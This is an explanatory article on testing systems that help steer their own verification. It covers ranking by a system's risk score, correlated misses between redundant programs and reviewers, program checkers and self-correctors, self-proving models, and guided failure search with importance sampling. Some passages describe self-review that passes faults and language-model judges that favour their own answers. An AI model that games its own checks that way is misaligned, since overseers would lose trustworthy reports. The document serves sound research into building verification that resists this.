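# Using the System Under Test to Guide Its Own Verification

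## How a system can steer its own test, and what a shared blind spot is

Verification means finding out whether a system does what its makers intended, and much of it is a search for faults. There are far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to choose where to look. They often use the system under test to guide that choice. They rank inputs by its confidence scores, start from its past failures, use its internal model of the world to predict what would happen, or have it attack or review its own output. This makes the search faster, but it can also steer testers away from faults the system cannot recognise.

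For example, the developers of a program that drives a delivery van might have 10,000 simulated traffic scenarios and want to know in which of them the van hits something. Running a full simulation is slow, but the program can compute a risk score for any scenario in a moment, because it uses that score on the road to decide when to brake. So the developers sort the scenarios by score and simulate the riskiest first. A cyclist swerving out between parked cars scores high, so the developers soon find out if the van hits the cyclist. A white trailer standing across the road under a bright sky may score low, because the program does not detect the trailer. The same defect makes the van drive into the trailer and puts the scenario at the bottom of the list.

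In this example, the van's program is the *system under test*, meaning the program, agent or model whose faults the testers are looking for. The risk score is the *guide*, meaning whatever determines which cases a search examines and in what order. The *verdict* is the decision about whether an examined case is a failure. Here it comes from the simulator, which registers collisions regardless of the risk score. A *failure mode* is a group of failures with a common cause, such as all the crashes into pale objects against a pale sky. A *blind spot* is a failure mode that a given guide or reviewer rarely or never finds.

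### Four jobs for the system under test

Sorting is the smallest role the developers could give the program. They could also let it skip cases by dropping every scenario that scores below some threshold. The trailer scenario would then never be tested, whereas sorting only delayed it.

Or the developers could let the program predict its own behaviour. Many learned agents contain a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what will follow from the agent's actions. Playing a scenario out inside that model may take far less computation than running the full simulation, so every scenario can get some attention. But if the world model leaves out the trailer, it predicts a clear road, and the developers see a van driving safely through a place where it would crash in the full simulation.

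The most consequential job a system can have in its own test is judging the result. Suppose the developers run the full simulation and then have the program judge from the recording whether the drive was acceptable. Even if the recording shows a crash, the case may still count as a pass. More computing time will eventually reach a failure that was ranked last in a sorted list, but it won't help find one that the search has already examined and passed.

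Engineers considered letting programs judge test results long before there were learned agents to test. In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe an argument about safety-critical software that was common at the time. It held that working out the correct output for thousands of test cases by hand is expensive, so a company should have two teams write the same program separately, run both programs on many inputs, and accept the output wherever they agree. Two earlier experiments had used this method without checking the agreed outputs, so an error common to both programs could have gone unnoticed.

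### Ordering, skipping and the search budget

A guide that only sets the order of an exhaustive search cannot change its result, as long as the developers finish the search and the system stays the same from one run to the next. Suppose that 40 of the 10,000 scenarios end in a collision and the developers simulate all 10,000. In random order, the first collision comes at about the 244th run on average. With a good ranking it may come on the first run, but both searches find the same 40 collisions. If an agent learns during the test, or a team repairs faults as it goes, the order can affect the result.

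Few searches are exhaustive. The *search budget* is the number of cases a search can examine before it must stop. Suppose the budget is 500, and the program rates 20 of the 40 failures risky and the other 20 safe. The 20 rated risky are all among its top 250 scenarios, and the 20 rated safe are all below the top 500. The developers could examine the top 500 scenarios, 500 drawn at random, or the top 250 plus 250 drawn at random from the rest.

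| How the 500 runs are spent | Risky-rated failures found | Safe-rated failures found, on average | Chance of at least one safe-rated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by rank | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All at random | about 1 | about 1 | about 64% |
| Half by rank, half at random | 20 | about 0.5 | about 40% |

A random sample of 500 out of 10,000 misses any particular failure with probability 0.95, so it misses all 20 safe-rated failures with probability of about 0.95 to the power 20, or 0.36. In the mixed search, each safe-rated failure has a 250 in 9,750 chance of being picked, about 2.6%, so the probability of missing all 20 is about 0.6.

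Counted in failures, the ranked search beats the random one by about 20 to 2. Its *coverage* is worse. Coverage means the share of the system's failure modes that a search has a real chance of reaching, and if the risky-rated and the safe-rated failures each form one mode, the ranked search covers half of them. Its record is misleading too. The developers see 20 collisions in the first 250 runs and then 250 clean runs in a row, which looks very much like a search that has found everything there was to find. The random search gives a duller but more honest picture: two failures in 500 runs suggest about 40 in 10,000, which happens to be right, although a single sample of that size can easily be off by a factor of two. (A guided search can yield an estimate of this kind as well, by the reweighting method called importance sampling, provided that every case keeps some chance of selection.)

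The mixed search loses no risky-rated failures in this example only because all 20 are in the top 250, and ranks 251 to 500 contain no more. If those 20 failures were spread evenly across the top 500, the mixed search would miss about ten of them in exchange for a 40% chance of finding at least one safe-rated failure. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the unseen failure mode might be. To raise that chance to 95%, the developers would need about 1,400 random runs, nearly three times the whole budget.

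### When two checks miss the same flaw

Random draws help against a bad ranking only if something detects the failures they turn up. Testers who doubt one judge usually add another, but the second adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first.

Suppose that two reviewers, A and B, each miss 10% of the flaws in a body of code. If their misses are independent, both miss a flaw 1% of the time. In general,

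P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two sets of misses overlap beyond chance. A *shared blind spot* is a failure mode that both the system and whatever checks it miss more often than independent misses would predict. In other words, it makes the covariance positive. Where a system reviews its own work, the first "miss" is the fault itself: the system got the case wrong, and then the review passed it.

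A high miss rate alone does not amount to a shared blind spot. Two careless reviewers who each overlook every flaw with probability one half, whatever the flaw, will together overlook a quarter of them, exactly as independence predicts. What creates the excess is unevenness among the flaws. The mathematics comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a study from NASA's Langley Research Center of what happens when several teams write the same program. Let *m(x)* be the probability that a programmer, or here a reviewer, drawn at random from some population fails on case *x*. Two reviewers who never communicate both fail on that particular case with probability *m(x)*². Averaging over a randomly drawn case *X* gives

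E[m(X)²] = (E[m(X)])² + Var[m(X)].

The first term on the right is the probability that both reviewers fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every case that can come up is equally hard. So even reviewers who work in perfect isolation will fail together more often than independent failures would, as long as some cases are harder than others for everyone like them. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another, and the two sets are equally likely. Each coin comes up tails half the time, yet both do so in 26% of tosses instead of 25%, because tails on one coin makes it more likely that both coins are under the conditions that favor tails.

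For the two reviewers the effect can be much larger. Suppose a tenth of the flaws are hard, and each reviewer misses a hard flaw with probability 0.55 and any other flaw with probability 0.05. Each reviewer then misses 10% of flaws overall. Both miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.25% of the flaws, more than three times the 1% expected under independence. The second reviewer therefore misses about a third of the flaws that got past the first, despite missing only 10% of all flaws. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind lowers the share that all three miss to about 1.7%, compared with 0.1% under independence.

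Eckhardt and Lee found the same shortfall when they analyzed a system that runs several versions of a program and takes a majority vote. They assumed a population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with the difficulty concentrated in a small share of the inputs. If the versions failed independently, five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but with the uneven difficulty it would take seventeen. On an input that more than half of all programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

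### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

When that theory appeared, builders of redundant software commonly assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Dual programs already controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in what became the standard experiment on the subject.

Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine and told them not to discuss it with one another. It described a simplified anti-missile system that evaluates fifteen geometric conditions on simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Twenty-seven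 programs entered, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a twenty-eighth, "gold" program, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more of the twenty-seven programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, three failed on 343, and eight failed on two. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that revisits the data. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above that expectation, and Knight and Leveson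 rejected independence for these programs.

Their examples of common faults show how programmers who never spoke to each other could make the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but at limited precision comparing cosines fails in borderline cases. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer remembered the case in which the angle between them is zero but forgot the case in which it is 180 degrees. This second fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the common faults. In a questionnaire, the students had named very similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which fits Eckhardt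 and Lee's model, in which difficulty varies from case to case but is much the same for everyone.

The result annoyed advocates of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to found it, and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were classroom work, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, that the task was small, and that a disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They said their own later experiment had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that its programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first publishing the result. They wrote that programs had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment, and that the students had done their own testing beforehand. They also pointed out that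 counting identical faults does not measure independence, which is a property of failures, because different mistakes in two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published a test of whether failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether the failures were independent, though they were arguing their own case and their tone shows it. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran the same kind of analysis on programs from another experiment, written by a more controlled process, and also found that the failures were not independent. The critics' broader suspicion was that professionals with a better process would share fewer faults. That question remained open because nobody had run the controlled comparison that could settle it.

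Knight and Leveson's experiment does not prove that redundant programs are useless, though people have often cited it as proof. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in their review *Modelling software design diversity*, recall that Knight and Leveson also grouped their programs into threes that voted. On average a trio was about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some trios were considerably worse than some of the single programs. A second check can be well worth having even if it shares a blind spot with the first, but multiplying their miss rates does not give a reliable estimate of how often both will miss a fault.

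Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. It used the original specification and varied the agent, the underlying language model and the programming language. Forty-eight of the 69 attempts passed the 200-test screen. On a million inputs, the programs produced 429 coincident failures, compared with an expected 115. Most of the failing programs made the same geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains the points. Changing the programming language did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81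 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still cut the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. That comparison overstates the benefit a little, since one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two sound partners will always outvote it. The worst trios still failed 419 times because a vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters share. The pattern extends beyond this task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that votes among programs from twelve language models achieved less than half of the gain that independent failures would bring.

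### Making the misses differ, and counting them

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to reviewers from a single population, for whom the same cases are hard. The general formula allows a better result, because a covariance can be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that what is hard for one team may be easy for the other. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) then applied the idea to finding faults in programs rather than writing them, and tried it on data from an experiment with railway-signalling software.

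In that experiment 27 students looked for faults by reading the code and another 36 by running tests. Each worked on two programs, and the experimenters had planted eight faults in each program. In the second program the readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers 49%, but they tended to miss different ones. For example, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. From these figures Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two readers working separately would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected, and one reader plus one tester 17.9%. If the reader's and tester's misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have left 21.7%, so the covariance was negative. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair would still leave fewer faults undetected than two readers,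 19.9% compared with 23.5%. The experiment used only sixteen planted faults and its subjects were students, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other software. More generally, though, if two methods are equally good when applied twice, using each once can never do worse on average than using either one twice.

All these calculations need a count of the flaws that both checks missed. The checks cannot provide it, because a flaw that two reviewers miss appears in neither report, and the record shows only that they agreed. The experimenters in the railway study could count joint misses because they had planted the faults. Knight and Leveson could count them because they had the gold program, but they acknowledged that they would also have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, including the gold one.

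Even with an outside verdict, ruling out rare joint failures takes a great many trials. Littlewood and colleagues calculate in their 2001 review that a tester must see about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and ten times as many for one in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, one in a billion would require 4.6 billion. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at such levels.

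## Program checkers that question the program they distrust

A second, separately written program is an uncertain check on the first, because testing cannot establish that the two fail independently. For some problems, a short routine can instead check a program's answer by running that same program on other inputs, with a proven limit on how often a wrong answer will pass. Blum and Kannan introduced these routines as *program checkers* in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989; journal version 1995). No general procedure can decide whether a given program performs its task correctly, so they settled for assurance about one answer at a time.

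### What a checker has to guarantee

Suppose that a program P is meant to compute a function T. A checker takes an input x and may run P on x and on as many other inputs as it has time for. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* sets two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker accepts it with probability less than 1/3.

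These probabilities come from the checker's random choices. They do not depend on how P's errors are spread over the inputs, so the second condition covers every wrong answer from any program, even one written to get past the checker. The figures 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary, because running the checker repeatedly and taking the majority result makes both kinds of error as unlikely as desired.

Under this definition, a checker may reject a correct answer P(x) if P is wrong on other inputs, because the checker's other calls may run into those errors. Accepting P(x) also gives no assurance about P's answer to the next input, which must be checked separately. Blum and Kannan suggested building checkers into finished software, where they would run alongside the program and add little to its running time.

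So far, the definition would let a checker compute T(x) with its own program and compare the two results. This is the two-version method again, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) points out that a mistake in one program is likely to appear in the other. The checker must therefore run faster than any correct program for T, not counting its calls to P, so that it cannot compute the answer itself.

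### Checking whether two graphs match

The standard example concerns graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs match, or are *isomorphic*, if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Trying every renumbering is impractical for all but tiny graphs, since twenty points allow about 2.4 billion billion. When Blum and Kannan wrote, nobody knew an efficient algorithm that worked for all graphs.

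Suppose P answers "yes" when run on graphs G and H, meaning that they match. The checker then uses P to find the matching, point by point. It marks one point of G, for instance by attaching a distinctive tail, marks a point of H in the same way, and runs P on the two marked graphs. If P answers "no", the checker moves the mark in H to another point. Once P answers "yes", the checker keeps that pair and goes on to the next point of G with a different mark. For graphs of twenty points this takes at most 210 calls. When every point is paired, the checker has a complete renumbering and compares the lines of the two graphs directly. If the graphs do not match, no renumbering can pass that comparison. The checker therefore always catches a false "yes", either because P contradicts it by answering "no" for every candidate for some point, or because the finished renumbering fails.

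A "no" is harder to check, because there is no matching to inspect. The checker picks G or H at random and shuffles the numbering of its points to make a new graph K. It then runs P on K and G, and on K and H. If G and H are different, a correct program will match K only with the graph the checker picked, so it will always pass.

Now suppose that the "no" was wrong and the two graphs do match. The correct answer to both new questions is then "yes", which contradicts the original "no". To pass, P has to match K with only the graph that the checker picked. But K contains no information about which one that was, because shuffling G produces the same graphs with the same probabilities as shuffling H. P therefore passes a round with probability at most 1/2, and *k* rounds with probability at most 2^−*k*, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for twenty rounds. *Interactive proofs* compares the procedure to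 a blind tasting of Coke and Pepsi, in which someone who cannot taste the difference can only get fifty pairs of cups right by luck.

The bound is the same for graphs of any size, and P is no more likely to pass if it is wrong about a large class of graphs. For example, a program that wrongly answers "no" for every pair of graphs in which each point has exactly three lines would fail in the first round, because it would match K with neither graph. A correct program always passes, so a single failed round proves that P has a fault, though its answer for G and H may still be right.

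### Correcting a program with its own answers

For some functions a faulty program can even supply the right answer. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld worked out the method, and Warmbrand's guide explains it. The simplest case is a linear function, one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). It follows that, for any number r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Suppose a program should multiply a number from 0 to 999 by 37 and keep the last three digits, with all sums wrapping around at 1,000, but it gives a wrong result for 512. A *self-corrector* draws a random number, say 305, and runs the program on 512 + 305 = 817 and on 305 instead of on 512. It gets 229 and 285. The difference is −56, which wraps around to 944, the correct result, since 37 × 512 = 18,944.

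If r is equally likely to be any number in the range, then so is x + r, so each of the two calls errs with probability *e*, the fraction of all inputs that the program gets wrong. The chance that at least one call errs is at most 2*e*, even if the program always fails on x. The self-corrector repeats the trial with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result. In Warmbrand's example, the program is wrong on a fifth of its inputs, so each trial fails with probability at most two in five. At that rate, wrong results still have about a 2% chance of forming a majority after 101 trials. If the program errs on only 1% of inputs, eleven trials bring the chance below one in 30 million. If it errs on a quarter or more, the bound for a single trial reaches one half and the guarantee no longer holds.

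So somebody has to establish that *e* is small. Ordinary testing would need a supply of correct answers to do this, but a *self-tester* needs very little outside information. It draws two random inputs and checks that the program's result for their sum equals the sum of its two results. A program that multiplies by 38 would always pass this test, so the self-tester also checks that raising the input by 1 raises the output by 37, a check that program always fails. The first test can show only that the program's answers are consistent with each other, while the second also compares them with the number 37, which comes from the specification.

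A self-tester passes programs whose error rate is below a lower threshold and fails those above a higher one, at whatever confidence level the user chooses. It guarantees no particular result for error rates in between. For multiplication modulo a number, Warmbrand gives thresholds of 1/864 and 1/16. By his formulas, 99% confidence takes about 7,100 rounds of testing, or some 21,000 calls to the program. Each corrected product then takes another 224 calls. This counts as efficient in the theory because the slowdown does not grow with the size of the numbers, but few engineers would accept it for routine arithmetic.

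The idea also works for much harder functions, such as the permanent of a matrix. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant except that every sign is positive, but it is far harder to compute. Richard Lipton showed in 1988 how to correct a program that computes it. To find the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix A, the corrector draws a random matrix R and runs the program on A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (*n* + 1)R. In the right number system, each of these is a completely random matrix on its own. Their permanents lie on a polynomial of degree *n*, so *n* + 1 of them determine the polynomial, and its value at zero is the permanent of A. If the program errs on at most one matrix in 3*n*, all *n* + 1 answers are right about two-thirds of the time.

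### Why this rarely extends to open-ended behaviour

P has none of the four jobs a system can have in its own test. Here it neither chooses the test cases nor judges the results. Its answers are safe to use because the random disguise hides the information P would need to give consistent wrong answers, such as which graph the checker picked, and because the verdict comes from a comparison of lines, a record of a random choice, or an equation, none of which P can influence. The guarantee needs both conditions. If P had access to the random choice, it could wrongly answer "no" and still match K with the right graph in every round.

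Few problems offer both. In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. According to *Interactive proofs*, a problem has a checker if it has an interactive proof in which the prover can work using only answers to the original problem, since those are all that P supplies. Graph isomorphism and the permanent qualify. The chapter's proof that a logical formula has no solution does not, because the prover has to count solutions, and a program that only decides whether any exist was not written to count them.

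In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum argued for building checkers and self-correctors into ordinary engineering software, but they had to adapt the methods to systems that compute with real numbers under time limits. Rounding can make an exact equation fail even when the program is correct. A real-time system may also have no time to generate random numbers, so they proposed generating and storing them in advance.

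The delivery van has no equation to adapt, because nobody knows how to turn a street scene into a random one while keeping a known relation between the right actions in the two. The developers could mirror each scene and require the van to steer the opposite way, but this check would miss mistakes that the van makes in both versions. A white trailer under a bright sky looks much the same when mirrored, so the van would drive into the trailer in both scenes and still pass the check because its two answers agree.

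Language models raise the same problem. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a check on a model's claim counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. In the paper's example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. An organizer who picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and compares it with the records will catch a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. This guarantee is weak. If the schedule violates one of 200 requirements, the organizer needs about 920 random checks for a 99% chance of finding the violation, and would do better to check all 200. For an essay or a business plan, nobody can write a complete list of requirements.

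### Models that prove single answers

When a task has an exact specification, a learned model can act as the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes *self-proving models*, which are trained to give a proof with each answer for a fixed, hand-written verifier to accept or reject. A model's benchmark score is an average, so it gives a user no assurance about any particular answer. The verifier's guarantee, called *soundness*, is that for each input it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, whichever model produced the answer.

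Training improves only the model's *verifiability*, the share of inputs from a particular distribution on which the verifier accepts its answer. If users start asking different kinds of questions, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the bound on the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer doesn't change.

Amit and colleagues tried this on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and the proof is the pair of multipliers 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 is 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. A wrong answer cannot pass, so *s* is zero for this task. An answer of 51 fails because it doesn't divide both numbers. An answer of 1 does divide both, but it fails because no multipliers can produce it, since every combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

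The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. One version learned from examples of correct answers with valid proofs. A second version learned from such examples and then had reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the verifier accepted. A third learned from examples that also contained intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the classical way to find the divisor and the multipliers.

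| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The larger problem is that the verifier rejects many correct answers. In the second row, it rejects 39.7% of all answers although only 1.2% are wrong, so about 97% of the answers it rejects are correct. With intermediate steps, it rejects 4%, and roughly a third of those are wrong. A user whose answer is rejected can ask the model again or compute the divisor some other way. The reinforcement learning run took over a month on one graphics processor, whereas each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

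The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce such proofs, but the task was one that a few lines of ordinary code solve perfectly. Each new task needs its own verifier, a proof that the verifier is sound and, in this work, its own model. Amit and colleagues also count models that write proofs in a formal language such as Lean as self-proving. These models apply more widely, because a single proof checker covers a great deal of mathematics. But the checker only confirms that the formal statement is proved, so somebody still has to make sure that the statement means the same as the original question.

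A learned verifier could in principle cover tasks where nobody can write a verifier by hand. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses learned verifiers and notes that self-proving models depend on hand-crafted ones. But a learned verifier usually has a measured average accuracy, not a bound that holds for every prover, and an average can hide a systematic error. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. They also ran simulations in which one model questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest.

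## Failure search trained on an agent's earlier mistakes

When testers have no equation for catching a wrong answer, as with the delivery van, they have to run the system and wait for it to fail. Training an agent usually leaves a long record of failures, and testers can use it to decide which runs to try first. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) introduced this method in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They trained a model to predict failures, using the mistakes of earlier, weaker versions of an agent, and then used the model to choose test conditions for the finished version.

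This guide has one advantage over the van's risk score. A simulator recorded the crashes, so the record includes crashes into things the agent never detected. If early versions of the van's program hit white trailers, the predictor can learn that white trailers are dangerous even though the current program still cannot detect them. The predictor cannot learn about failures that the earlier versions did not have, or about conditions they never encountered.

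Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent, both trained by trial and error in a simulator. One drives a car around a track and fails if it hits a wall. The other keeps a humanoid body standing and fails if the body falls. Each test run, or *episode*, starts from an initial condition, either the shape of the track or the body's starting pose. A typical humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, which is more than the agent used in all of its training.

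### How the predictor learns and searches

The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough data for training a failure predictor, but its earlier versions failed much more often. For each training episode, the developers record the initial condition, the stage of training, the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. They discard the start of training, when the agent fails from almost every initial condition. They train the predictor on the remaining episodes to estimate the probability that a given version of the agent will fail from a given initial condition.

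The search then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a large number of initial conditions at random, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Compute the predictor's score for each one.
3. Run the final agent from the condition with the highest score.
4. Stop if the agent fails, and otherwise start again with new draws.

Each round draws new conditions because the predictor can be wrong. Repeatedly running the condition with the highest predicted risk would be fastest if the predictor were perfect, but if that condition were safe, the search would never end. Drawing more conditions per round makes the search rely more on the predictor. This helped in these experiments, where drawing ten times as many made the search about twice as fast, and drawing a tenth as many made it more than four times slower.

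All this assumes that the old and new versions fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the probability of failure is the difficulty of the condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent. The same conditions are then hardest for every version, so a ranking learned from a weak version also applies to a strong one. If the weak version fails 100 times as often, it also produces examples of failure 100 times as fast.

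The assumption is wrong if training introduces new failures. A later version of the driving agent might, for example, go faster and skid on a bend that a slow early version took safely. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Across 50 versions of their humanoid agent from different points in training, the failure rate went up as well as down, and the last version was not the most reliable.

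### Estimating how often the agent fails

The search shows that the agent can fail, but not how often it will. Importance sampling, the reweighting method mentioned earlier, corrects for the choice of the worst conditions. The tester draws conditions from a *proposal distribution*, meaning the probabilities with which a guided search draws its test cases, and gives less weight to failures in conditions that the proposal favours. If *p(x)* is the natural probability of condition *x* and *q(x)* its probability under the proposal, the estimated failure rate after *n* runs is

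(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that failed.

If the proposal draws a type of track 50 times as often as it naturally occurs, each crash on such a track counts as one-fiftieth of a crash.

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true failure rate, provided that *q(x)* is above zero for every possible condition in which the agent can fail. As long as a poor predictor gives these conditions scores above zero, even very low ones, it affects only the variance, or how widely the estimates scatter around the true rate.

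The proposal with the least variance favours conditions in proportion to the square root of their failure probability. To see why, let *r(x)* be the probability that the agent fails in condition *x*. A run contributes p(x)/q(x) if it fails and zero otherwise. The average contribution is the same for every valid proposal, so the variance is smallest when the average squared contribution is smallest. That average is

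the sum over x of p(x)² r(x)/q(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least the square of the sum of p(x)√r(x), and it reaches that minimum when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√r(x).

Suppose that two kinds of track are equally common, and that the agent always crashes on the first and crashes once in 100 runs on the second. The square-root rule draws them in a ratio of 10 to 1, which gives a variance per run of less than 0.05. Drawing them in a ratio of 100 to 1, to match the failure probabilities, gives a variance of 0.25, no better than random testing, because each rare crash on the second kind of track then has a weight of about 50. If each condition always led to the same outcome, *r(x)* would be either 0 or 1, the square root would change nothing, and the best proposal would draw only failures.

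Testers do not know *r(x)*, so they use the predictor's score instead. They draw a condition at random and keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its score. Uesato and colleagues also allow other powers of the score. A higher power may work better if the predictor overestimates the risk, and a lower power if the predictor underestimates it.

### Results for driving and the humanoid

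For each task, Uesato and colleagues searched for failures in five separately trained agents. They then measured how many episodes each estimator needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
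| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction in episodes | 14 times | 34 times |

The speed-ups in the third row are based only on the number of episodes. With the time for training the predictor included, the guided search found a failure 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where it took a little over an hour instead of three days.

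The gain is smaller for estimating risk because that is harder than finding a failure. A search can stop at the first failure of any kind, but a good estimate needs failures of every important kind in the right proportions.

A simpler method is to replay the conditions in which earlier versions failed. For the humanoid, replay took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But an agent can learn to handle every recorded condition and still fail elsewhere, and then replay will never find a failure. This happened with one of the five humanoid agents and in driving, where the agents had practised on harder tracks than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of the recorded conditions could occur in the driving test, and none made the final agents crash.

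The guided estimates also helped choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared the 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing found no failures in 36 of them after 500,000 episodes in total. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen on average.

### A failure region that the predictor rates as safe

An example shows how a guided estimate can go wrong. Suppose an agent always fails in two separate regions of conditions, each with a natural probability of 0.0001, and never fails elsewhere, so its true failure rate is 0.0002. Earlier versions failed often in the first region and rarely in the second, so the predictor gives the first a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.000001. It gives safe conditions a score of 0.0001. The tester has a budget of 10,000 runs and uses square-root weighting.

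| | First region | Second region | Safe conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural probability | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |
| Predictor's score | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Square root of the score | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Expected guided runs out of 10,000 | 99 | 0.099 | 9,901 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0101 | 10.1 | – |

About 91% of such tests miss the second region and give an estimate of about 0.0001, half the true rate. In most of the others, the agent fails once in the second region, and that single failure has so much weight that it raises the estimate to about 0.0011, or 5.5 times the true rate. The average over all tests still equals the true rate, but almost no single test gives an estimate close to it.

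The tester would typically see no sign that the test had missed the second region. With about 99 failures from the first region, the calculated standard error is only 10%, so the tester would report a failure rate of about 0.0001 with some confidence. Plain random testing finds only one failure in each region on average. It misses the second region about 37% of the time and both regions about 14% of the time, but a tester who has seen only one or two failures knows the estimate is rough. For a 95% chance of reaching the second region, random testing needs about 30,000 runs and the guided test about 300,000.

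Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that this can happen in a more general setting. In their example, conditions follow a bell curve and the system fails at both extremes, but the tester's proposal is centred on only one of them. As failures become rarer, the true error grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the sample stays modest. If failures begin four standard deviations from the centre on each side, fewer than one guided run in a quadrillion reaches the neglected side. To avoid this problem, Arief and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the failure rate instead of the rate itself, but the limit is guaranteed only if the failures form a particular geometric pattern.

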